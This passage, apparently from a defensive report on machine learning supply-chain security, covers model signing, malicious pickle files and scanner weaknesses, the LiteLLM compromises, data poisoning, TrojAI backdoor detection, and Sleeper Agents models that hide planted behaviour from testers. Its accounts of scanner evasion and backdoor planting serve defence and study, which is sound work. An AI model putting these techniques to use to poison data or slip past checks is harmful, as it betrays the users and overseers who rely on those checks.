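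Only some publishers sign their models. NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, and IBM signed its Granite 4.0 models, released that October, but Hugging Face does not require signatures. As long as unsigned models are common, an attacker can remove a signature and few users will be suspicious. The agency can guard against this by recording which of its publishers sign their work and rejecting any unsigned file from them.

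A valid signature proves that someone with access to a particular key or account signed exactly these files. It does not show that the signer was honest, that nobody had stolen the account, or that the model card is accurate. A correctly signed model can contain malicious code or a backdoor, or be an old version with a flaw that the publisher has since fixed.

### Attestations about how a component was built

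An attestation can record some of what happened before a file was signed. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), another OpenSSF project, defines a standard attestation for software builds. The build system, which turns source code into a finished package, writes a statement that lists the package's hash, the source code and settings it used, and its own identity. Level 1 requires only that this statement exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and Level 3 also requires the service to protect its signing key from the people whose code it builds.

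A user checks the signature, compares the hash with that of the downloaded package, and confirms that the source and build service are the expected ones. These checks would expose an attacker who stole a maintainer's password and uploaded a package from a laptop. They would not have stopped the Event-Stream attack, because the new maintainer had permission to change the source.

*PyPI in 2025* (Ingram, 2025) reports that about 17% of uploads to PyPI that year included an attestation. The agency can therefore expect attestations for some of its Python libraries, but it cannot reject every library that lacks one.

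The same idea can work for models, with the training data and code as the inputs and the weights as the output, but it is harder in practice. A software build often takes minutes on a standard service, while training may take weeks on a company's own machines, with no independent service to record the process. Other people can sometimes check a package by rebuilding it and comparing the files, but repeating a training run is expensive and often gives slightly different weights. Users therefore mostly have to trust the system that produced the attestation. Even an accurate attestation does not show that the data is safe, because it can record the hash of a poisoned dataset.

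### Datasets that consist of web links

Some datasets are too large, or raise too many copyright problems, to distribute as files. Their publishers instead release a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the contents. The content at those addresses can change while the list stays the same, so a correct hash or signature on the list does not show that the data is unchanged.

Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested how easily an attacker could exploit this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*. The domain names of some listed websites had expired, so anyone could buy them. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections with hundreds of millions of links, for $60. They bought some of the domain names and received requests from people downloading the datasets, but did not send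 altered images.

The remedy is to publish a SHA-256 hash of each picture along with its address. After the researchers warned the publishers, six of the ten datasets in the study got hash checks, and a popular download program added support for them. People who use older lists or leave the check off are still exposed. The check also discards pictures that a website has resized for harmless reasons, which shrinks the dataset.

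Hashes don't detect tampering that happens before the publisher computes them. The same study describes how someone could edit Wikipedia articles just before a scheduled copy of the whole site, leaving editors too little time to undo the changes. Everyone who downloaded that copy would get the false text, and its hash would match. If the agency's letters came as a list of links, its staff should download the letters once, keep that copy and examine it before training.

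### Traceability records for models

A signature covers one release, but a model may have passed through several organisations. *Supply Chain Traceability Principles* (IR 8536; Pease, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) describes NIST's scheme for this problem in manufacturing. Each organisation records what it did to a product, and secure digital links connect its record to the earlier ones. NIST's *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework* (2026) explains that suppliers can verify products without revealing trade secrets, and that different industries can adapt the scheme. The final version of IR 8536 came out in September, when the example software was still under review.

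An earlier set of slides, NIST's *Manufacturing supply chain traceability*, names five types of record: make, assemble, transport, receive and employ. A buyer traces the records back from the finished product. These types could fit the letter-sorting model fairly well. The base model's developer would write a "make" record with hashes of the weights and training data, and whoever fine-tuned the model would write an "assemble" record that links to the "make" record. The hub would record the transfer, and the agency would record that it received the file and where it installed it.

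Tying a record to a component is easier for models than for machines, because a model's hash is computed from the file itself, while someone can move a label from a real part to a fake one. A company could also use these records to commit to a hash of its training data without publishing the data, so that an auditor could later confirm which dataset it had used.

Fine-tuning can change all of a base model's weights, so the base model's original hash no longer matches anything in the finished file. The buyer has to believe the "assemble" record or compare the two sets of weights. Assembly usually doesn't cause this problem. For example, an inspector can still examine a chip on a circuit board.

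The larger obstacle is getting people to write the records. A manufacturer can require them from its suppliers by contract, but a volunteer on a hub has little reason to write them, so the scheme looks most promising for models from companies that want government customers. Hubs could create the transfer records automatically and make the others easy to add, much as PyPI has done with attestations. Even so, for the agency's pseudonymous publisher, the chain would probably begin at the hub, with no record of how the model was trained.

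## Checking libraries and model files for dangerous code

An authentic file from a known publisher can still contain code that runs as soon as someone opens it. The agency's staff can reduce this risk by choosing a safe file format, scanning files, pinning library versions, checking them against lists of known flaws, and loading untrusted files in isolation.

### Why opening a model can run code

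A program holds a model in memory as a set of linked objects. Serialisation turns those objects into a file, and loading the file rebuilds them.

Most machine learning software uses Python, whose built-in serialisation format is pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding saved objects, which a small interpreter inside Python carries out one by one. Some of these instructions import a function by name and call it. This lets developers save almost any object, but it also lets a file call functions unrelated to the model, such as one that runs commands on the computer. Those commands have the same permissions as the program that loaded the file. Security researchers have warned about this since 2011, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025).

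Datasets can contain code too. Some come with a script that loads the records, and files from NumPy, a common Python library for arrays of numbers, can contain pickled objects. A plain text table of letters and labels has neither, so the agency should prefer one if the publisher offers it.

### Choosing a safe format

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 to deal with this problem. As *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) explains, a safetensors file has a short header with the name and type of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. The file contains no instructions to carry out. Outside auditors have examined the format, and Kellas and colleagues report that it is considered secure. The format doesn't protect against a backdoor in the numbers, because the loader reproduces them exactly.

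The format also leaves out the model's structure. An installed library usually supplies it, but some publishers put their own Python code beside the weights. Hugging Face's Transformers library has a "trust remote code" setting that downloads and runs such code. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz report in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* that developers often leave it switched on. With that setting on, a safetensors file gives little protection against a dishonest publisher.

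Other formats try to store the whole model safely by describing its structure as data. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined loading methods that promise both security and a complete model. It found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a file run any code its author chose. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, a popular library for building neural networks. The paper's survey of practitioners found that labels such as "safe mode" strongly affect how secure people feel.

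PyTorch's "weights only" loader, now the default, lets pickle files use only a short list of functions. This blocks most attacks but also some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues sampled 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) had at least one model that the loader would reject. Some library developers turn the restriction off so that their users' models keep working. PickleBall, the researchers' own loader, works out from each library's source code which functions its models need. It blocked all 84 malicious files in a test but also rejected 51 of 252 harmless ones.

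Pickle is still common, though less so among new models. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues looked at 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and 44.9% contained pickle files. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 929 of 10,023 repositories (9.3%) created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had passed 1,000 monthly downloads. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier study included models of every age and relied on file extensions, while the later one covered only new repositories and checked doubtful files individually. The 929 include repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular has 7.2 million downloads a month.

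Many repositories offer the same model in both formats. In that case the agency can avoid the problem by downloading only the safetensors file.

### Scanning model files

If a model comes only as a pickle file, staff can scan it before loading it. A scanner reads the file's instructions without carrying them out. Most scanners check the functions a file calls against a list of dangerous functions, a list of permitted ones, or both. Hugging Face runs a scanner called PickleScan on uploaded files and shows the result to users.

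Two recent studies measured how well these tools work. Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on 1,051 files, 92 of them malicious. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, tested the same three scanners and ModelAudit on 336 files, 84 of them labelled malicious. The two sets overlap because Qin and colleagues built theirs partly from the smaller one.

| Scanner | Harmless files flagged (1,051-file test) | Malicious files missed (1,051-file test) | Files not scanned (1,051-file test) | Harmless files flagged (336-file test) | Malicious files missed (336-file test) |
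|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 4.9% | 8.4% | 20.7% | 6.3% | 10.7% |
| PickleScan | 28.7% | 0% | 1.7% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| Fickling | 99.5% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 100% | 97.6% |
| ModelAudit | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 36.1% | 2.4% |

The error rates from the larger test exclude files that a scanner failed to read, which makes ModelScan look better than it was. It wrongly passed seven malicious files and, judging by the published rates, could not read another nine. In total, it missed 16 of the 92 malicious files, or about 17%. Staff should treat a failed scan as a reason to reject a file.

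Ali and Case found that Fickling could not read PyTorch's archive files and crashed on some others, while Qin and colleagues report that it scanned nearly everything. These results seem to conflict, possibly because the studies used different versions or counted failures differently. Both found that Fickling flags nearly every harmless file, so its results alone would not help the agency choose a model.

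False alarms are common because the same function can be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. In their survey of popular repositories, Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" and found nothing malicious. Most were image models that used an ordinary Python function for looking up part of an object. Hugging Face had marked another 2,998 of the 8,859 scanned files "caution", so users see warnings often enough to start ignoring them.

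Scanners miss malicious files for two main reasons. The file may call a function that isn't on the scanner's list of dangerous functions, or it may be packaged so that PyTorch can open it but the scanner can't. An attacker can also run the public scanners on a file before uploading it, and keep changing the file until it passes.

Malicious files are so rare on a real hub that false alarms far outnumber them. Ali and Case ran all four scanners on 10,000 public models, and 565 triggered at least one warning. Only eight of these were malicious, so a reviewer would have to examine about 70 flagged models to find each malicious one.

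In a larger search of 145,000 models uploaded in spring 2026, Ali and Case's own tool found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. ModelScan detected 29% of these, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. One of the 41 would have given an attacker remote control of the user's computer. It was online for three days and had 108 downloads before their tool flagged it, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had caught it. A quick check of the file size would have exposed it, because the page described a language model that should have needed about 300 MB, but the weights file was only 10 KB.

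Newer scanners check how a file uses a function as well as which function it calls. DITTO, the tool that Qin and colleagues built, traces this without running the dangerous steps, then uses a language model to assess whether the result looks like normal loading. It scanned all 1,051 files, missed no malicious ones and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, averaging 4.2 seconds per file. Its accuracy depends heavily on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly simple demonstrations that did no real damage, while with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes. An agency using such a tool would need to record which language model it ran and retest the tool after changing models.

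### Fixing library versions

Libraries are themselves code, so a safe file format cannot make them safe. The first safeguard is to control which code the agency installs. Unless staff specify a version, an installation program normally fetches the newest release, which may have been published minutes earlier. Developers can prevent this by pinning packages with a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of each one.

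The attack on LiteLLM, a library that connects software to AI models from many companies, shows why pinning library versions is useful. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI. The code collected passwords and access keys and sent them to a server the attackers controlled. Willison (2026) explains in *24th March 2026* that in one version, the code ran even if the user never used the library after installing it.

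According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked the package 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. By then it had been downloaded more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and fetched the latest version each time. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), written by the maintainers, puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, and a separate count found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's figures are probably more complete because it runs the site and measured from upload to removal.

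People noticed the malware quickly partly because it had a bug. It kept starting copies of itself, which crashed the machines it was meant to steal from, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys*. Callum McMahon, one of the people who reported it to PyPI, confirmed the malicious code in an isolated container with Claude's help, as Willison (2026) describes in *26th March 2026*.

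The maintainers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran while preparing its releases. Scanners are also part of the supply chain, so the agency should pin them as carefully as its other software. LiteLLM's official container image had pinned versions and was unaffected.

Users can also receive a package they didn't ask for, as a dependency of another. Willison (2026), in *25th March 2026*, cites a count of 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which had no version limit that would have kept out the bad releases. The agency's lock file therefore has to include the libraries that its libraries need.

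Attackers compromised LiteLLM again on 21 October. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that they used stolen GitHub credentials to push and approve the compromised release. According to the maintainers' account, summarised in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* (Neely, 2026), the attackers pointed the official release system at a lookalike repository, and the system built, signed and published the result. The bad version was available for about two hours, and nobody knows how many people installed it. Someone who checked only the signature would have accepted it, but a lock file made before that day would have kept it out.

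Pinning does not check whether a version is safe. If staff had made their lock file during those two hours, it would have pinned the malicious version. PyPI therefore recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installation program ignore releases less than, say, three days old. This would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, but it does not protect against malicious code that stays hidden for longer. It can also delay urgent fixes, so PyPI advises users to let security updates through sooner.

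### Matching versions against known flaws

Once the versions are fixed, software can compare each one with a public database of vulnerabilities. ABC, the company in NIST's example, neglected this check when it kept using a component with a known flaw. The check is automatic and takes little effort, which is important because machine learning libraries bring in so much other code. Gao and colleagues counted 305 direct and indirect dependencies for Transformers, compared with 14 for requests, a popular library for fetching web pages.

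The databases list only flaws that somebody has found and recorded. Digregorio and colleagues noticed "a remarkably low number" of recorded flaws in the loading methods they studied, then found six more. An empty result may therefore mean that a component is safe or that few people have looked at it.

Records of malicious releases can also arrive late. The publishers of PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models, warned users on 30 April 2026 that some versions contained malicious code. OSV's database entry, *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), is dated 29 June. Other databases may have listed the problem earlier, but an agency that relied on this entry alone would have learned of it two months after the warning.

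Such attacks can be over long before any database lists them. In November, attackers took over Microsoft's Agent Framework package on PyPI and published two malicious versions in about half an hour, as Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. Matching versions against a database works better for ordinary mistakes, which stay in old releases for years.

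### Loading untrusted files in isolation

If the agency still wants a model that exists only as a pickle file, staff can load it on a separate machine that has no passwords or letters on it and no connection to the agency's network. Malicious code may run there, but there is little for it to steal. Staff can then save the weights in safetensors format and move only that file to the main server.

They can also run the model in isolation and watch what it does. Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, loads and runs a model while recording its requests to the operating system, such as requests to open a file or connect to another computer. It then looks for harmful sequences, such as reading a password file and then sending a similar amount of data to an outside address. This works however the code is disguised, because the code must make those requests to do damage. ModelShield detected all 29 published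 methods of evading scanners that the researchers tried, which none of the four scanners did. It raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless files in the smaller test. Its median time per model was 12.3 seconds.

However, ModelShield missed 37 of the 84 files labelled malicious. Of these, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and most of those only printed a message. Four crashed before they could do anything, and one had been wrongly labelled. The other nine are more worrying, because they needed Windows or a package that the test machine lacked, and they might work on the agency's server. ModelShield caught five of the nine once the researchers had installed the packages. Staff should therefore make the isolated machine as similar to the real one as they can.

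They should also run the model on some sample letters instead of only loading it. Of the 41 malicious models that ModelShield found on Hugging Face, 19 did nothing suspicious until someone used them. Code that waits for a certain date or a particular input could still pass this test.

Ali and Case recommend using both scanners and isolation, because a scanner can find code that never runs during an isolated test. The case for isolation is stronger, because it limits the damage even when both methods miss the dangerous code.

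### Library code that weakens a model

All of these checks look for code that attacks the computer. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz describe library code that makes the model easier to fool without attacking the computer.

The method works because all the packages in a Python program share the same memory, and any of them can change the settings and functions of the others. An attacker who controls one small dependency can use it to alter how the program prepares inputs for the model or reads the model's outputs. The main library's files and the model file stay the same on disk, so their hashes still match.

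One of their examples concerns resizing images, which Lohn's 2021 brief also used to illustrate a weakness in library code. Programs usually shrink a picture before giving it to a model. Some methods average all the pixels in an area, while others keep only a few and discard the rest. With the second kind, somebody who changes only the pixels that are kept can make the small picture look quite different from the large one. Gao and colleagues show that a dependency could switch a program from the safer method to the weaker one, even though the developer had explicitly chosen the safer one. If the agency's software shrinks scanned letters before reading them, a sender could then prepare a letter in which the software reads different text from what a clerk sees.

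Vulnerability scanning would not detect this change, because the altered package has no database entry until somebody discovers the change, and its code contains no known flaw. The package also opens no suspicious files and contacts no other computers, so a tool like ModelShield would not flag it. A reviewer might mistake a line that changes one setting in an image library for a compatibility fix. An accuracy test could also miss the change, since the model would still handle ordinary letters about as well as before.

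Gao and colleagues demonstrated these changes but do not report any attacker using them, so the risk is less established than that of password theft. They suggest examining the source code of every dependency for code that tries to overwrite parts of other packages. Packages rarely have a good reason to do this, so there should be few enough cases for people to review, but the reviewers need to understand machine learning as well as security. Transformers alone has 305 dependencies, so few agencies could examine them all without automated help.

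Library developers don't seem to be doing it for them. The same researchers used language models to search 549,635 issues and proposed changes from 50 popular machine learning projects for mentions of supply chain safeguards. Safeguards came up in 1.8% of TensorFlow's, 1.4% of PyTorch's and 0.9% of Keras's. Popular Linux projects had a similar range of shares, so machine learning developers are not unusually careless. Many projects discussed pinning, but mostly to make results repeatable.

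The agency can use pinning for the same purpose. Staff could keep a fixed set of letters, including some scanned ones, and compare the model's exact outputs for those letters before and after every library update. They could then investigate any unexplained difference. The comparison would miss a change that affects only specially prepared letters, unless the set happened to include one.

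## Testing data and models for planted behaviour

A backdoor in a model's weights contains no code, so file scanners cannot find it, and pinning the model's version only keeps the backdoor in place. To look for one, the agency's staff have to examine the training data, the weights or the model's behaviour.

### How poisoned data produces a backdoor

NIST's *Trojan Detection Evaluation* uses the example of a model that tells stop signs from speed limit signs. An attacker adds a few training pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled "speed limit sign". Training adjusts the model until its answers match the labels, and only the square separates these pictures from those of other stop signs. The model therefore learns to call a stop sign with a yellow square a speed limit sign, while still recognising ordinary stop signs.

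An accuracy test misses planted behaviour because its examples don't contain the trigger. A larger test doesn't help much. Testing the agency's model on 20,000 ordinary letters instead of 2,000 would measure its accuracy more precisely but would probably not reveal an attacker's odd phrase.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) traces awareness of the problem to *BadNets*, a 2017 paper that planted backdoors in image classifiers and found that they could survive when someone adapted the model to a new task. A careful reviewer might have noticed the mislabelled stop signs in the training data. *Poison Frogs* (2018) removed that clue by using poisoned pictures that looked normal and had correct labels.

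### How many poisoned documents it takes

Earlier studies of language model poisoning assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. Even a small percentage of a large model's training data is an enormous amount of text, so poisoning seemed impractical. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

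Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, spread over all four sizes, were trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the larger ones had much more clean text in their training data. The other half were models of the two smaller sizes, trained on either half or double that number of tokens per parameter. Each training set also contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

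To see whether this had worked, the researchers measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. They considered the attack successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

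For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If all documents were about the same length, someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250. Limiting the share of text from untrusted sources doesn't help much either. The Coalition for Secure AI's example recipe takes 5% of its text from forums, which would be several million documents in a training set of this size.

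A smaller set of experiments tested a different backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. The researchers then continued training on clean text only, and the backdoor gradually weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, but they made only three such comparisons and drew no general rule. They got similar results when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. This experiment is closest to the agency's situation, because the agency also fine-tunes a finished model on somebody else's examples.

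The study does not show whether the same number would work on today's leading models, which are much larger than 13 billion parameters. Writing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. Companies normally train a model further before release, which might remove a backdoor. A 2024 study that Reese and colleagues summarise found that three of four kinds of attack survived this further training when 0.1% of the original data was poisoned. The gibberish attack survived at 0.001%. An attack meant to make the model obey harmful requests did not last as well.

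The number of poisoned examples needed probably also depends on the trigger. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) tried to plant two kinds of secret rule in language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models learned a simple rule as the number of examples grew, but a rule as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem never worked better than chance. The figure of 250 is therefore best read as applying to simple triggers, such as a fixed phrase, although those are also the easiest for an attacker to use.

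### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A dataset can influence a model's behaviour even if no record in it mentions that behaviour. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues instructed one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes expressed a fondness for cats too, with answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" They saw this reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also with one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Another group found it in a Gemma model.

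A reviewer who searched those numbers for references to cats would find none. The best protection is to know which model produced the data, which a record of ancestry that lists only the base model would leave out. If the agency's staff ask a chatbot to write extra practice letters, their bill of materials should name the chatbot, its version and the instructions they gave it. If somebody later finds a problem in the chatbot, the staff will know that the letter-sorting model may have picked it up.

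The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model. If that is right, the risk depends on how the student was trained, so staff should also record the fine-tuning method. The explanation is harder to check for the GPT models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

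### Checking a dataset

The agency can start with source records. If its 20,000 public letters came from 30 contributors, staff can look for a contributor whose letters have unusual labels, or who added many letters just before a release. They can also filter out records with obvious faults. A filter for gibberish would have caught most of the poisoned documents in the Souly experiment, since each contained at least 400 random tokens, but it would not catch a normal letter with a false label.

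A search for repeated phrases can help because a fixed trigger has to appear many times. Suppose an attacker has added 200 letters that contain the phrase "amber lantern" and labelled them all "archive". Staff could list every short phrase that occurs at least 50 times and almost always with the same label. The list would include the trigger, but also phrases legitimately tied to one label, such as "parking permit". Someone would have to check whether each phrase is relevant to its label. An attacker could make the trigger harder to find by using a writing style instead of a phrase.

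Outlier detection means looking for records that don't fit. One common method is to divide the letters into ten parts, train a checking model on nine, and see where its predictions for the tenth differ from the labels. This finds scattered mistakes quite well. It can fail against a backdoor, because about 180 of the 200 "amber lantern" letters would be in the nine training parts, and the checking model would learn the false rule and predict the false labels. Staff can avoid this by training the checking model only on letters they have labelled themselves, even if they have just a few hundred.

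Reese and colleagues report that, in one study of language models trained on human preferences, poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to produce harmful behaviour, and simple anomaly checks did not stop the attack.

### Three ways of checking a model

When the training data is missing, staff can examine only the model. They can search for a trigger, look for unusual patterns in the weights, or compare the model with a clean one.

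A trigger search, or trigger inversion, looks for an input pattern that makes a model give a particular wrong answer. For an image classifier, a program starts with a random patch, puts it on a set of clean pictures, and adjusts it step by step until the model gives them all the same chosen label. It repeats this for each label. A large enough patch can fool most models, so the warning sign is an unusually small one. Text is harder to search because a program cannot change a word slightly, as it can a pixel. PICCOLO, a tool from Purdue University, gets round this by replacing the unknown word with a probability for every word in the vocabulary and adjusting those probabilities gradually.

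Weight analysis examines a model's weights without running the model. Researchers collect many clean and backdoored models, calculate statistics from each one's weights, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The units inside a network can swap places without affecting what it does, so the same position in two files may hold unrelated numbers. Sorting the numbers before comparing them is a crude but workable fix. The larger problem for the agency is that it doesn't have dozens of backdoored models like its own to train the classifier on.

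Comparing a model with a clean reference is easier if the model was fine-tuned from a known base. Staff subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned ones and examine only the difference. Reese and colleagues found that this made detection significantly easier. This method requires an accurate record of the base model and cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the base.

### How TrojAI tested the detectors

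The largest public test of such methods was TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced it in 2019 and started work in 2020. The programme called a backdoor a "trojan" and assumed the buyer had received a finished model from someone else and had little or no access to the training data. Research teams from companies and universities built the detectors, and NIST ran the tests with help from several laboratories.

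A typical round went like this:

1. The evaluators trained a large set of models for one task and planted backdoors in about half of them.
2. They published some of the models, with the answers, so that teams could develop their detectors. They kept the rest secret.
3. Each team sent NIST a program. NIST ran it on an isolated machine, where it gave each secret model a probability of having a backdoor.
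4. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Teams could try again roughly every 12 hours.
5. The evaluators used another secret set, the holdout models, to check whether a team had merely tuned its program to the test.

IARPA describes this as iterative development in which each round was followed by an analysis of the conditions under which the detectors worked. By the end, the evaluators had made 19,264 models, from networks with a few small layers to language models with 9 billion parameters.

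The triggers also became more difficult. Early ones were coloured polygons on traffic signs. Later ones worked only in a certain part of the picture or in a certain colour, and some changed the whole image like a photo filter. The evaluators had to train the clean models well, because a detector can easily mistake an ordinary weakness for a backdoor. Models often learn false shortcuts without any attacker, such as associating cows with grass. False alarms remained a problem throughout the programme.

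At first the main score was cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. A detector that gave a backdoored model a 1% chance of having a backdoor would lose 4.6 points, compared with 0.7 for answering 50%. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such losses, so the programme switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. ROC-AUC does not set a cut-off, so an agency cannot work out from an AUC of 0.9 alone how many clean models it would reject.

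### From image models to language models

Scores were high almost from the start. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) lists two entries with an AUC of about 0.89 and notes that several teams also met the target on the holdout models. The table shows the best trigger-search results that Reese and colleagues report for some of the rounds.

| Round | Task | Models in the test set | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
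| June 2020 | Classifying images | 100 | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Classifying images | 288 | 0.93 |
| March 2021 | Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 504 | 0.95 |
| September 2021 | Answering questions about a text | 360 | 0.92 |
| September 2022 | Classifying images | 216 | 0.86 |
| February 2023 | Finding objects in images | 185 | 0.93 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 1.00 |

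Weight analysis was less consistent. A fairly simple classifier scored 0.99 in the September 2022 round, well above the trigger search. In February 2023, when the evaluators used more varied models and datasets, no version of the same classifier scored above 0.56, which is close to guessing. Weight analysis also tended to perform worse on larger models, although differences between model designs make that comparison uncertain.

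When the evaluators ran detectors from each of three early image rounds on models from the other two, many did well only on the round their makers had built them for. One team's detectors became more general over time, though. NIST warns on its results page that the scores "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality".

The perfect score for language models calls for even more caution, because the test set had only 12 models. If half of them had backdoors, a detector that misses 39% of backdoored models would still catch all six about one time in 20. The backdoors were also fairly easy to find, because each trigger phrase led to a fixed response and training had made both phrases unusually predictable. Given only the word "mercury", one model would continue with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger.

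BAIT, the Purdue team's tool, uses this predictability to search for the planted response instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of a possible response, adds it to several ordinary prompts, and checks whether the model then produces the same sentence nearly every time. In the team's own test on 125 models, 122 of them open-weight, BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98, while older methods adapted to the task averaged 0.61. The test included versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma.

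Less reliable triggers can be much harder to detect, and an attacker who can send the agency many letters may be satisfied with one that works one time in three. The official round included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later ran the four best detectors, all with perfect scores, on models whose backdoors worked less often. Results varied a lot, and the worst was no better than guessing. Performance fell less in an earlier question-answering round, where the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05.

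The evaluators also made language models that responded less predictably to the trigger. These models answered the question correctly and then advertised an invented product, with new wording each time, so a tool like BAIT has much less to find. BAIT may not suit the letter-sorting model either, because the name of an office is too short to stand out as a planted sentence.

In Kaneko's newer experiments on open-weight models, an existing trigger search produced examples good enough to reconstruct the attacker's rule when the rule was simple or moderately complex, though more examples were needed as complexity grew. Reese and colleagues still call large language models an unsolved security problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an idea or the course of a conversation instead of a phrase.

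Lohn told Congress in 2022 that there was no good way to know whether a downloaded model had a backdoor. There is now a good way to detect a simple backdoor, in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed response, but his statement still holds for the wider range of backdoors that an attacker could choose.

### Removing a backdoor

TrojAI's second phase, from 2022, added mitigation, which means making a backdoor harmless while keeping the model useful. Some methods change the weights, for example by training the model further on clean data. Others reject suspicious inputs or alter them slightly before the model processes them.

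NIST scored these methods by fidelity, which is the share of the backdoor's success that the repair removes multiplied by the share of the model's normal performance that it keeps. If a trigger worked 90% of the time before the repair and 9% afterwards, while accuracy fell from 80% to 76%, the fidelity would be 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

The best image methods did well. One learned from 288 earlier models and reached 0.94 by correcting the signals inside the network as it processed each picture.

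Language models were much harder to repair. In the December 2024 standings, the leading entry scored 0.52, and the triggers in its repaired models still worked 66% of the time on average. An entry under the name of NIST's example program scored 0.45. The gap is small partly because the formula treats every clean model as fully repaired, so a program gets credit for leaving clean models alone. Another team reduced the triggers' success to about 40%, but its models then scored only 25% on a four-option multiple-choice exam, the same as guessing.

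Kristopher Reese, who managed the programme, told AFCEA, a defence communications and electronics association, that distillation was "a pretty reliable mitigation to remove some of the triggers". In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. The experiment with cats and numbers is a reason not to assume that the smaller model inherits only the behaviour an agency wants.

Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove planted behaviour. Reese and colleagues describe *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study of models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived several kinds of safety training. Training on examples meant to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the problem from testers.

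### Backdoors that no test can find

Better detectors would not solve the problem completely, because some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove this for two kinds of tester in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

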